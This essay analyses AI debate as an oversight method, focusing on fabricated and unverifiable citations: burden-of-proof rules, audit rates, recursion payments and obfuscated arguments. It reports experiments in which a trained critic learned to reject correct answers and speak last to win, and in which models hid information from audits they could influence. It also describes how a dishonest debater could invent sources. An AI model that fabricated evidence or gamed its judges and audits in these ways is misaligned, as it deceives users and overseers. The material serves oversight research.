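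A verified quote can still be selective, like the one about patients under 50. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) suggests that an opponent could answer a cherry-picked quote with further quotes, here the sentence about all the patients. It also warns that some claims can't be supported by a short quotation, and that statistical claims need stronger protocols.

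Irving, who worked on that project, told Filan something similar in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022). Few facts are known to every human, he said, so quotations give debates more places to end. But he didn't think one quote was ever enough, and planned for debaters to answer each other's quotes. Even then, debaters that make only accurate claims can choose which ones to present and in what order, as Holland, Zhu and Xue observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

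### A listener from 1800

Sometimes a source is out of reach because the judge is too far removed from the facts. In a thought experiment from online discussions of debate, a time traveller has to convince someone in 1800 that he played the video game Fortnite before he left. An equally knowledgeable opponent says he didn't. The listener has never heard of computers or the internet and has no way to look them up.

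Defenders of debate argue that the traveller wouldn't have to explain all of modern technology, because the opponent has to pick one claim to attack and the debate narrows from there. If the opponent denies that electricity can do such things, the two might end up arguing about whether balloons rubbed on hair push each other apart, which the listener can try without understanding the whole explanation.

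This is a good reply about electricity, because electricity works the same way in 1800. But suppose the opponent accepts that Fortnite exists and says only that the traveller didn't play it that day. Nothing in 1800 is evidence either way. Even a flawless account of his game wouldn't settle the question, because someone who had never played could give one too.

Claims about compound K divide in the same way. Debaters may be able to explain how the drug acts on the body to a judge who knows no pharmacology, but no explanation will show whether certain patients went back to hospital in 2017.

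### Does the honest debater know the source is false?

Most of these moves assume that the honest debater knows it is facing a false citation. Debate theory often treats the two sides as equally informed. Barnes and colleagues' argument for cross-examination relies on the debaters being copies that "know everything the other knows". In a more recent model that Irving describes, both debaters draw on the same set of heuristics, which in practice means they are the same AI model or similar ones.

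Even when both debaters start with the same knowledge, the honest one can't be sure that a study is fake. The liar may know that it has just made the study up, but its opponent knows only that it doesn't remember any such study. How strongly that suggests a fake depends on how many real studies the honest debater would recognise. Suppose half of all citations like this one are invented. If the honest debater would recognise 90% of the real ones, a study it doesn't recognise is 91% likely to be fake. If it would recognise only 30%, the probability is 59%.

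Cross-examination can help even if it produces nothing to show the judge. If ten copies of the opponent each give a different number of hospitals, the honest debater has good reason to suspect that the source is invented, and can use its remaining turns to pursue that. It learns very little if all ten agree. A distorted citation is easier to deal with, because an honest debater that has read the study knows the findings, and one that hasn't may be able to get a copy.

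At 59%, an honest debater should say that it doesn't recognise the study, rather than that the study doesn't exist. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters for admitting ignorance when they can justify it, which would protect an honest critic here. A dishonest critic of a genuine study will call it a fabrication outright, so a judge who is swayed by confidence will find the dishonest objection stronger than the honest one.

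## Who should bear the burden of proof for an unchecked source?

The judge in the compound K debate has to give a verdict even if nobody can open the registry study. The citing debater can say that its opponent hasn't disproved the study, and the opponent can say that nobody has proved it. So the judge needs a burden-of-proof rule for treating disputed claims that neither side has settled. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) quotes Gaskins, who calls the burden of proof in law "a decision rule for drawing inferences from lack of knowledge". Gaskins distrusts it because he thinks skilful advocates exploit it to use arguments from ignorance against each other.

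### Four rules for the same hundred debates

Suppose that 100 verdicts each depend on one disputed source that the judge can't open, and that 80 of these sources are genuine. A debater who cites one of them is defending the right answer if the source is genuine and the wrong answer if it is false.

| Rule | What the judge does with a disputed source | Result in the 100 debates |
|---|---|---|
| Accept by default | Believes it unless the opponent refutes it | 20 wrong verdicts |
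| Reject by default | Disregards it unless the citing debater shows that it is genuine | 80 wrong verdicts |
| No verdict | Returns "not established" if the case depends on it | No wrong verdicts, 100 undecided cases |
| Pay to pursue | Lets a debater go on arguing about it only if that debater gives up some of its score | Depends on what the judge does when the arguing stops |

If the judge has to pick a winner, it does best here by accepting unchecked sources by default, because most of the sources are genuine. Returning no verdict avoids every error but leaves every question open. With these numbers, it does less harm than accepting by default only if a wrong verdict is more than five times as bad as an undecided case. That could easily be true of advice about a dangerous drug, but it is less clear in training, where an undecided debate teaches the debaters nothing.

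### The mix changes once debaters learn the rule

The mix of 80 genuine sources and 20 false ones describes debaters that haven't yet adapted to the judge. Suppose the judge accepts sources by default, and training raises the number of false sources to 120 while the number of genuine ones stays at 80. Accepting by default now gives 120 wrong verdicts, while rejecting by default gives 80. A developer who measured the mix before training would have chosen to accept by default, and that choice would have caused the increase in false sources that made it the worse rule.

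Rejecting unchecked sources by default removes the reward for inventing them. It also pushes honest debaters to look for evidence that the judge can open. If they find such evidence in 50 of the 80 debates where they had relied on a source the judge couldn't open, errors fall from 80 to 30.

But critics would also adapt to this rule. The 100 debates include only sources that an opponent chose to dispute. There might be another 300 in which the opponent recognised a genuine study and let it stand. If a bare denial is enough to exclude a source, a critic's best strategy is to deny the source in all 300 as well. These would be spurious challenges, meaning objections to genuine sources made only because they may win. Barnes and colleagues had told judges to accept whatever both debaters agree on, but under this rule a critic has no reason to agree to anything.

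Requiring proof can also make an honest debater lose when suitable evidence exists in principle but not in the required form. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020), the follow-up to the physics debates, includes a tree of arguments for the correct answer to a problem about icebergs. According to a note beside the tree, the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on node 9, because its author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes would be available. To fix this, the debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. This single example doesn't show how often the problem arises.

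### Letting the judge stay undecided

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a research programme at New York University and Anthropic that produced the most developed version of the no-verdict rule. A human judge chooses between two answers and says how confident they are, and the debaters' rewards depend on that confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in answer A, the debater defending A gets a small reward and its opponent gets a small penalty.

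Debaters in this scheme have to back up factual claims with evidence, such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run. Bowman says this requirement keeps the debates from immediately descending into deception and invention. Even if one debater argues far better than the other, the judge should stay at 50-50 unless the evidence is fully satisfactory. Bowman calls this a preference for precision over recall. He accepts that many debates will end without an answer, as long as the answers judges do give are right.

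If the registry study is the only evidence on compound K, the judge stays at 50-50 whether or not the study exists, so inventing it no longer wins the debate. But a losing debater still has a reason to cite something uncheckable, because a draw is better than a loss. Suppose the honest debater has shown the judge an openly available trial with 900 patients, and the judge is 90% confident that the drug doesn't work. The dishonest debater then cites a closed registry of 40,000 patients in which the drug worked. A real registry of that size might outweigh the trial, so the case now depends on whether the registry exists, and the judge has to go back to 50-50.

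The judge could refuse to let a source it can't check unsettle a case that checked evidence has already settled. This seems right to me as a training rule, since otherwise any losing debater could force a draw by citing one. But it means rejecting unchecked sources by default whenever there is other evidence, so the judge will sometimes dismiss a large genuine study in favour of a small checked one.

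Judges who are allowed to stay undecided can still make confident mistakes. Bowman reports an experiment with human debaters and judges in which the judges could read only short excerpts from a story. After months of practice, the judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

After the talk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked what would happen if both AI systems were confidently wrong, so that neither could find the counterargument. Bowman answered that the human has to check everything, including whether the evidence comes from the sources the debaters name. He expected successful debates to be close to proofs, which would make them long and expensive, and said they wouldn't work for every question. The rule therefore protects the judge mainly by leaving questions like the one about the closed registry unanswered. "Not established" accurately describes the result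 of that debate, but a doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe the drug.

### Making debaters pay to continue

Barnes and colleagues found a different problem in their human experiments. In each round, the debaters made claims and objected to each other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. If the debater who picked that claim was chosen at random, a dishonest debater could return to the same question each time they were chosen, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could understand.

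Barnes and Christiano describe their solution, which they call recursion payments:

1. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue.
2. If neither will pay, the debate ends.
3. If one will pay, it chooses which claim to pursue.
4. If both will pay, the rules select one of them at random.

For example, if winning is worth 1 point and each payment costs 0.05, twenty repetitions use up everything the dishonest debater could have won.

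The payment stops a debater from stalling, but the judge still needs one of the other three rules to decide what to believe about the registry study when the debate ends. Requiring critics to pay before they challenge a source might also affect which sources they dispute.

Suppose that further argument helps the judge a little, so that it rejects 60% of the false sources that critics challenge and 40% of the genuine ones. A critic gets 1 point if the judge rejects the source and nothing otherwise. If failed challenges lose no points, critics challenge all 100 sources. The judge then rejects 32 of the 80 genuine sources and accepts 8 of the 20 false ones, making 40 errors, twice as many as if it had accepted every source.

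With a half-point deduction for each challenge, a critic gains a net 0.1 points on average by challenging a false source and loses 0.1 by challenging a genuine one. Critics that know which sources are false will challenge only those 20, and the judge will make only 8 errors. This large improvement depends on the size of the deduction. If it is 0.05 points, a critic still gains 0.35 on average by challenging a genuine source, so the small deductions Barnes and Christiano had in mind wouldn't discourage such challenges.

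It would also be hard to keep the payment at the right level. If critics challenge only false sources, the judge might start rejecting every challenged source, and spurious challenges would then always succeed. If further argument gives the judge no information, true and spurious challenges succeed equally often, so no payment can separate them.

Barnes and Christiano also let debaters state probabilities and score them on accuracy, which would help an honest critic who is unsure. If judges just picked the better answer, a debater who claimed to be 99.99% sure would usually beat an honest one who said 98%, because the claim would turn out true 98% of the time. Under their scoring rule, the overconfident debater gains very little when right and loses heavily when wrong. This would suit a critic who thinks a study is 59% likely to be fake, but someone has to find out whether the study is fake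 before anyone can score the 59%.

### Critics that learned to object to everything

The worry about spurious challenges has some experimental support. In July 2026, a small research team published an update on training models through debate, using questions from the harder levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. One copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model, proposed a solution and another criticised it. In the longer version, the proposer could reply and the critic then had the last word. The judge, the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, never saw the correct answers, and its verdicts determined the rewards.

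The team compared debate with two other ways of training the proposer. One rewarded it directly for correct answers, which they expected to set a ceiling on performance. The other rewarded it when the same judge approved its solution without hearing from a critic, which they expected to set a floor. Proposals became more accurate under every method, and with the weak judge, debate finished between the other two. When the team also used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the methods no longer clearly differed. That judge could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start of training.

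After about 50 training steps in the longer debates, the weak judge's verdicts agreed with the correct answers much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained a mistake, for instance by saying that a solution "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the longer debates, the critic also learned to agree at first that the proposal appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened with the stronger judge, but more slowly and less severely.

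The team blamed the rules of the game, which rewarded the critic for getting proposals rejected and always let it speak last. The critic had nothing to gain from admitting that a proposal was right. The team suggested either penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They didn't know whether such changes would make the game sound or just lead critics to exploit the rules in another way.

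Proposals improved even while the judge was rejecting so many good ones, probably because training ran eight debates on each question and compared each proposer's reward with the average of the eight. If the judge accepted, say, 20% of correct proposals and 5% of incorrect ones, correct proposals would still earn more than average. The proposer would therefore learn to write better solutions even though it usually lost.

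This is weak evidence about debate in general. The published curves come from a single run of each method on one set of questions. The team also put more work into the prompts for debate than for training without a critic. They didn't test a critic that stayed fixed while the proposer learned, and they mention forthcoming work in which such a critic may do better than a trained one.

Nobody in the experiment cited a source, so I am inferring that critics would learn to say "this source is fake" in the same way. I think this is reasonable, since the reward would be the same and the accusation is even easier to make. A judge can't check a spurious complaint about a closed registry against the registry itself, as it could with a complaint about a proof.

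The encouraging part of the result, that proposers improved, seems less likely to carry over to unchecked sources. Proposers improved because the judge was still more likely to accept a correct solution than an incorrect one. If the judge can't open a cited study, it may be no more likely to accept a genuine study than an invented one.

### Why scepticism works when evidence can't be false

Economists have studied burdens of proof through persuasion games, in which interested parties choose what evidence to show a decision-maker. Their best-known result strongly favours a sceptical judge. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) sets out the argument, which goes back to two papers from 1981.

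Suppose the maker of compound K knows that the drug reduces readmissions by 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and can prove the true figure by opening its records. It wants doctors to believe the figure is as high as possible. If the figure is 30%, the company will prove it. Doctors can then infer from silence that the figure is at most 20%, so a company with a 20% drug will prove its figure too, and then a company with a 10% drug will do the same. Only a company whose drug doesn't reduce readmissions stays silent, so doctors are right to infer from silence that the figure is 0%. Economists call this unravelling. It needs no opponent, because a company that bears the burden of proof has its own reason to disclose any benefit.

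The argument changes if the company may have no records. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who can verify whatever the two sides submit but can't verify how much each side knows. Silence might then mean ignorance, and Shin concludes that the unravelling argument "has no force". Ben-Porath and colleagues give a formula for what the decision-maker should believe about a silent party. If v is the true figure and v* is the estimate after silence, then

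v* = E[v | no evidence, or v ≤ v*].

The estimate v* is the average among parties that have nothing to show and parties hiding a result no better than v*. If the four figures for compound K are equally likely and the company has records half the time, v* is about 11.7%. Companies with records showing 20% or 30% reveal them, and the others stay silent. A doctor would have guessed 15% before hearing anything, so silence should lower the estimate, but not to zero. If honest debaters often can't produce a source, this suggests discounting a claim made without one rather than rejecting it outright.

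An opponent can make up for some of the judge's weaknesses. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between interested parties isn't generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge. This is encouraging for AI debate, which is zero-sum. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that hearing two opposed parties works better than an arbitrator's own investigation when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are. He attributes this advantage to how an adversarial procedure can allocate the burden of proof.

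Who bears the burden also affects what evidence the parties bring. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, model a patient who sues a doctor for negligence but has limited evidence. If the court presumes negligence unless the doctor adds more, a careful doctor who has helpful records will produce them, so failing to produce any suggests negligence. If the court presumes the opposite, the doctor has no reason to produce anything, and the court learns little from silence. Either presumption can sustain itself, and an explicit rule can select the better one. By the same reasoning, a debater who has a copy of the registry study should have to show it, because the judge can then learn something from a failure to do so.

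*Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) describes a debate in which the burden of proof depends on what the other side has just shown. Five facts bear on a decision, each favouring one of two debaters, and a listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. Both debaters know all five facts, but the listener has time for only two arguments. Under the best rules, the first debater shows one fact in its favour and the second has to answer with a particular kind of fact. For example, if the first shows fact 1, only fact 2 will do as an answer, while fact 3 has to be met with fact 4. The listener also learns something when a debater can't give the required answer, and so learns more than the facts shown. Under these rules, the listener chooses the wrong side in only 3 of the 32 possible situations.

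All these results depend on evidence that can't be false. Glazer and Rubinstein state that a debater cannot lie about a fact. Demougin and Fluet make "the usual assumption that false evidence cannot be fabricated". Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example that playing a sonata on the piano proves that someone can play, because a person who can't play couldn't do it, whereas banging on the keys proves nothing because anyone can do that. They add that a deed to a house proves only that its holder has owned the house or has acquired a forgery. A citation that the judge can't open proves no more than banging on the keys, since a debater can produce it whether or not the study exists.

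If debaters could lie in the game with five facts and the listener kept the same rule, the second debater would win every time by claiming to have the required answer. The listener would then be wrong in 16 of the 32 situations instead of 3, which is no better than guessing at random.

Some models let debaters make false statements. In Lipman and Seppi's 1995 model, as Glazer and Rubinstein summarise it, debaters can also bring evidence to refute each other, and those who convey wrong information face severe punishment. A small amount of provable evidence is then enough to support an outcome in which the listener believes a particular party unless the opponent refutes that party. This is a reasonable argument for accepting an unchecked source by default when the opponent can open and quote it, but it doesn't extend to an invented study.

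## When is it enough to check only some sources?

A developer who can't look up every source could look up a few and punish debaters heavily for any fakes. A debater might then do better not to invent studies, even if most of the invented ones would go undetected.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a fabricated citation gains the dishonest debater g points if nobody catches it. The developer audits each citation with probability p, and an audit of a fake detects it with probability d. (p and d had different meanings in the earlier calculation of the judge's accuracy.) A debater caught with a fake loses the g points and receives a further penalty, F.

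On average, then, a fake earns g(1 − pd) − Fpd. If the debater's alternative is to cite nothing and gain zero, fabrication doesn't pay when

p > g / (d(g + F)).

If g is 1, F is 9 and d is 0.9, the developer has to audit just over 11% of citations. In the earlier example of 100,000 debates, this would cut checking time from nearly 17,000 hours to about 1,850.

The required audit rate depends heavily on the penalty, F. An audit rate of 1.1% is enough when F is 99, but it has to be 56% when F is 1. If the debater loses only what it gained from the fake, F is zero and the formula gives 111%, which is impossible. Taking away the win is therefore not enough unless every source is audited and every audit catches a fake.

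In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) derive nearly the same condition for AI agents that report to each other, but also account for the effort of preparing each report. If inventing a study saves the debater work worth 0.2 points, the minimum audit rate rises from 11% to about 13%. (Their printed inequality swaps the two effort terms, which would make low-effort lies easier to deter.) They also tested random spot-checks on a trader and a risk manager, both played by GPT-4.1. The risk manager rarely approved bad trades at any audit rate tested, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much auditing is necessary.

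### Costly state verification

Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name costly state verification. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers an investor and a firm, where only the firm knows how much its project earned. An audit costs money but reveals the true figure without error. If a claim of low earnings always triggers an audit, the best contract looks like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum, and nobody checks its accounts unless it says it can't pay.

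Townsend then shows that auditing only some of these claims can leave both sides better off. Suppose a firm that earned 100 owes the investor 50, and a firm that earned 40 owes 20. The first firm can save 30 by pretending to be the second. If an audit exposes it, the investor takes all 100, which is 50 more than the firm owed. Ignoring the auditor's fee, the investor needs to audit only 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%, of claims of low earnings under the formula.

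Townsend suggests that if the penalty for getting caught lying is severe enough, the investor can audit as rarely as they like, as long as the audit rate stays above zero. With no audits, the firm has no reason to tell the truth.

The firm in this model knows what it earned, whereas a language model may believe that a study it made up is real. An 11% audit rate is just enough to stop a debater from gaining by citing a study it knows is fake. A debater that thinks a study has a 30% chance of being real still gains 0.3 points on average by citing it. To make debaters cite only sources they are at least 90% sure of, the developer would have to raise the penalty from 9 to 99 at the same audit rate.

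### When audits punish honest debaters

An audit can also wrongly mark a genuine source as fake, for example because the auditor searches for the wrong title or misreads a table. If the probability of this error is f, an honest citation loses points on average when p is above g/(f(g + F)).

If f is 20% and the other numbers stay the same, this upper limit is 50%. The developer has to audit more than 11% of citations to deter fakes, but less than 50% to keep honest debaters citing sources. If the developer audited every citation, an honest debater would lose an average of one point for each genuine source it cited.

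Raising the penalty and auditing less often doesn't solve this. Whatever the penalty, at the lowest audit rate that deters fabrication, false alarms take away f/d of the honest debater's gain, which is 22% here. The developer has to make the audits more accurate.

One way to do this is to allow appeals. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes how simple automatic checkers often reject correct answers in mathematics, and tests a system in which a language model rechecks the answers they reject. For citations, a program could search for every audited title and a person could recheck those it didn't find. If this cut f to 4% but let a few more fakes through, lowering d to 80%, the minimum audit rate would rise to only 12.5% and honest debaters would lose only 5% of their gain.

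### When audits can't detect the fake

If d is zero, no audit rate is high enough. Even if the developer had an auditor ask about every closed registry, the auditor would learn nothing, and a fake would still earn g points, however severe the penalty for getting caught.

If the auditor can't confirm a source, it could mark that source as fake, which amounts to a burden-of-proof rule that rejects unchecked sources. A genuine closed registry would then fail the audit as often as an invented one, so f and d would be equal. Any audit rate that stopped debaters from citing the invented registry would also stop them from citing the genuine one.

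An average value of d can also be misleading. Suppose audits detect 90% of fakes among openly published studies and none among closed registries. If half of all citations are of each kind, the average is 45% and the formula gives an audit rate of 22%. A dishonest debater can still avoid detection by inventing only closed registries.

The value of d also depends on what the auditor looks for. In the compound K case, a search of publication databases would probably expose the invented study, but not the false report of a real one. Audits that only checked whether sources exist would teach debaters to distort real studies instead of inventing them. This would still be some improvement, since an opponent who can open a real study can quote it.

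### Checking after the debate

An audit can take place after the debate, which allows some checks that are impossible during it. The developer can record the verdict, hold back the reward, and spend days or weeks looking up the source before scoring the debaters. A debater that invented a source then loses points even if the judge believed the source was real.

A late audit corrects the reward but not decisions already based on the verdict. This matters little in training, where nobody acts on the verdict, but more if a doctor has already prescribed compound K. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* allows for a few mistakes, but the system it describes is used inside a company for alignment research.

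*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of how models learn from unreliable checks. It covers training that, like the mathematics experiment with critics, compares a model's rewards across several attempts at each question. The model again improves if the checks reward good answers more often than bad ones. It drifts in no consistent direction if they reward both equally often, and gets worse if they reward bad answers more often.

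By that standard, auditing even 1% of citations would help, since debaters would be rewarded slightly more for citing genuine sources than fake ones. But a debater that has to argue that compound K works has no genuine study to cite. It can only cite a fake or cite nothing, so a slightly higher reward for genuine sources doesn't deter it from citing a fake.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the theory on programming tasks, using automatic tests that let some wrong programs pass. As the theory predicts, wrong programs did not become more common in any of the three groups of runs. In two groups, they didn't clearly become rarer either, even after twice as much training. Close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the developers could have identified in advance. Weak audits of citations might similarly leave a steady number of fakes among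 the sources hardest to check.

The training method can also weaken the penalty, because it divides the rewards for each question by how widely they vary. Suppose a model debates the same question eight times, citing a fake in four debates and nothing in the other four. With an 11% audit rate and a penalty of 9, the average reward for a fake is zero before this adjustment. In about two-thirds of such groups, audits catch no fakes, and the four fakes together score +4 after the adjustment. When an audit catches one, the large penalty makes the rewards vary much more, so they are divided by a larger number and the four fakes together score only about −1. Training would therefore still favour fabrication. To prevent this in the example, the developer would have to audit about 31% of citations or leave out the adjustment.

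### An experiment in which a few checks did harm

Audits can deter debaters only if the debaters learn from the penalties. A judge could also use a few checks just as evidence for its verdict, but in a small 2026 experiment, this made the judges' verdicts worse.

The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, including their political systems, history and unresolved problems. He then produced 106 questions. Each question required combining several facts and had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. The correct answer is "strengthened", because the state had to learn to smelt iron and its rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

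Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, debated each question. Both could read the description of the continent. One defended the correct answer and the other the wrong one, and each made three statements. The researcher generated three transcripts for each question, 318 in all. The judge was either another copy of the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

The judge couldn't read the description, but it could ask an oracle whether the text supported a particular assertion. The oracle, another copy of the 70B model, had the text and could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The researcher allowed the judge 0, 1, 2 or 5 questions, and also allowed the 70B judge 20 questions in a subset of 39 cases.

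| Questions allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

The 70B judge was wrong more than four times as often with one question as with none. To find out why, the researcher read the debates that a judge got right without questions but wrong with them.

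In some cases, the judge asked about an honest claim that was true or roughly true, and the oracle rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text stated that the government had paid, but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed the penalty. The oracle answered "no", when "not addressed" would have been more accurate, and the honest debater lost credibility over two unimportant words. Rejections like this accounted for about 60% of the 70B judge's new mistakes.

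In other cases, the judge asked about a claim by the dishonest debater that was true but irrelevant. The oracle confirmed it, and the judge wrongly concluded that the dishonest debater had the better case. In the blockade debate, for instance, a dishonest debater could truthfully say that the state had lost its supply of tin, but that doesn't show whether its economy ended up stronger. This pattern accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's new mistakes.

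The researcher blamed the oracle's mistakes more on his design than on debate. A better oracle could identify which part of a claim the text supports. Confirmed but irrelevant claims seem harder to deal with, because the oracle's answers were correct and the judge gave the claims too much weight. A larger judge might make this mistake less often, but people also tend to trust a speaker whose facts check out.

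The experiment used models that were small and old by the standards of 2026. The 318 transcripts cover only 106 questions, so they are not 318 independent tests, and the 8B judge's rise from 18.6% to 21.4% could easily be chance. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence that many checks help, since a judge that was wrong 1.9% of the time would average less than one mistake in 39 cases.

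The researcher told the dishonest debater to argue convincingly, but not to fabricate sources. The judge also did remarkably well without any checks, which suggests that the transcripts often contained clues to the right answer. In the blockade question, the suggested argument for the correct answer includes a year and a percentage, while the one for the wrong answer has no figures. A debater willing to invent figures could have removed that difference. The experiment therefore shows that checks can mislead a judge, but it doesn't show how they would affect a judge when a debater makes up evidence.

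### Who should choose what to check?

In this experiment the judge chose which sources to check, and it often picked ones that didn't matter. The judge usually knows less about the subject than either debater, so it may not recognise which claim the case depends on. The developer could instead pick sources at random or let the opposing debater choose.

One advantage of random checks is that debaters can't influence them. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can influence the checks on its own reports. The model reported how much each part of a question had influenced its answer, and the experimenters tested some of these reports by changing one part at a time. The model lost points if its report didn't match the tests. Because the tests were noisy, even a truthful report lost some points on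 average.

If the experimenters tested only the parts that the model called important, the model did best by calling nothing important, because they then tested nothing. If they gave every part some chance of being tested, whatever the model reported, the model did better by telling the truth than by hiding everything. When Zhang and colleagues explained the payoffs to five commercial models, the models almost always hid what was important under the first rule and told the truth under the second.

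A judge that always audited the most prominent citation might likewise teach debaters to mention their fakes only in passing. This would be less of a problem in a debate, because a citation mentioned in passing persuades less. The audit rate can reasonably depend on how much a citation could gain the debater, but it should never be zero. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies rules that set a different rate for each kind of report. With the numbers used above, a citation worth 0.1 points needs an audit rate of only about 1.2%.

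Random checks also waste effort, since most of them fall on genuine sources. An opponent who knows which source is fake can direct the judge to it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, a judge who checks only the step the opponent names has to read about 20 bits for an input of a million bits, and letting the judge choose what to read at random would barely reduce that number. However, this result assumes debaters with unlimited abilities and checks that are always right. A real opponent may only suspect that a source is fake, and a dishonest one can pick a true claim that the oracle is likely to reject, like the one about the penalty paid "without dispute".

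The opponent also needs a reason to look for fakes. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) models an auditor that gains points for catching misbehaviour and loses points for each audit and each false accusation. If a catch earns 10 points, an audit loses 1 and there are no false accusations, the auditor gains points on average only while more than 10% of citations are fake. Once deterrence brings the share below 10%, the auditor stops looking and the fakes can return. The paper's solution is a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards.

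The developer could avoid this problem by running the random audits itself and letting the opponent choose additional checks. The opponent's checks would happen during the debate, when they could still change the verdict. The random audits could come afterwards. If they were frequent enough, a debater would expect to lose more than it gained by inventing a source that an audit could expose, even if the opponent never noticed it.

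## What if the false source is hidden among hundreds?

An opponent can point the judge to a false source only if it knows which source is false. When a case rests on one registry study, the opponent has only one source to suspect. But a debater could cite 200 studies, and its honest opponent might be sure the conclusion is wrong without knowing which study to attack.

Barnes and Christiano ran into the general form of this problem in their physics debates. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that the honest debater knew must exist but couldn't locate. They call this an obfuscated argument. They had found rules to deal with evasive, ambiguous and repetitive opponents, but none to deal with obfuscated arguments.

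### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater says that it is prime, and gives two claims in support:

1. No prime below X divides it.
2. No prime between X and the number itself divides it.

The debater chooses X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be false. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but not which. If it could always tell which, it could find a factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a number like this.

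The same trick works outside number theory. The dishonest debater picks a new claim that would support its answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the answer is wrong. It then argues that the new claim is true and implies the answer. In the compound K case, it might say that the drug improves kidney function, and that if it does, it lowers readmissions. Since the drug doesn't lower readmissions, one of these statements must be false, but an honest debater who has never seen any kidney data can't tell which one.

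The dishonest debater can defend each statement in the same way, which turns two statements into four. In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic version, exactly one statement is false no matter how many times the debater repeats this, and each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and the honest debater can say only that each has about a 0.1% chance of being false.

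Sound arguments can be just as long as obfuscated ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart. A dishonest critic of a sound argument can say the same thing as an honest critic of an obfuscated one, that there must be an error somewhere but it doesn't know where. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the obfuscated one. When Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of their physics answers, each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. To side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

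An honest debater can sometimes reply that its opponent would have found an error if there were one. This might work for RSA-2048, because checking the proof behind a primality test is much easier than factoring the number. For that reason, Barnes and Christiano don't think their example would defeat debate. But in other subjects an expert's confidence may come from having seen many similar cases, and a debater can't easily pass that experience on to a judge.

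### Two false studies among 200

Barnes and Christiano wrote about steps of reasoning, and applying the problem to citations goes beyond what they claim. Suppose the dishonest debater says that compound K is safe to take with each of 200 common medicines, and cites one study for each. Two of the studies are false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong because hospitals have reported too many bad reactions among patients who combine compound K with other medicines, but the reports don't show which combinations are responsible.

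If the judge can open all the studies but has time to check only ten, chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one of the false ones is

1 − (190 × 189)/(200 × 199) ≈ 9.8%.

The judge would have to check 137 studies to have a 90% chance of finding an invented one. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly 23 hours for one debate. A heavy enough penalty might still deter debaters from inventing studies, but it wouldn't help the judge reach the right verdict in this debate.

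Suppose the debater instead claims that most of the 300 studies of compound K found a benefit, and says that 200 did. If this conclusion is wrong, at least 50 of those 200 studies must be false. Ten random checks then have about a 95% chance of finding a false one, and eight are enough for a 90% chance. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which a debater says that two-thirds of the published papers on a question support its answer.

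The second argument, the claim about most studies, is also safer when the debater is honest but careless. If an honest debater misreports 1% of its sources, it has only a 13% chance of getting all 200 right, so an argument that needs all of them will usually contain a mistake. The second argument would easily hold despite two mistakes, so the judge can forgive an occasional error in it and become suspicious only if the checks turn up several.

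Citing more sources doesn't by itself make an argument safer. If a debater says that 50 of 99 papers support its answer, one false paper is enough to reverse the majority. As Li and colleagues point out, the opponent then has to check all 50.

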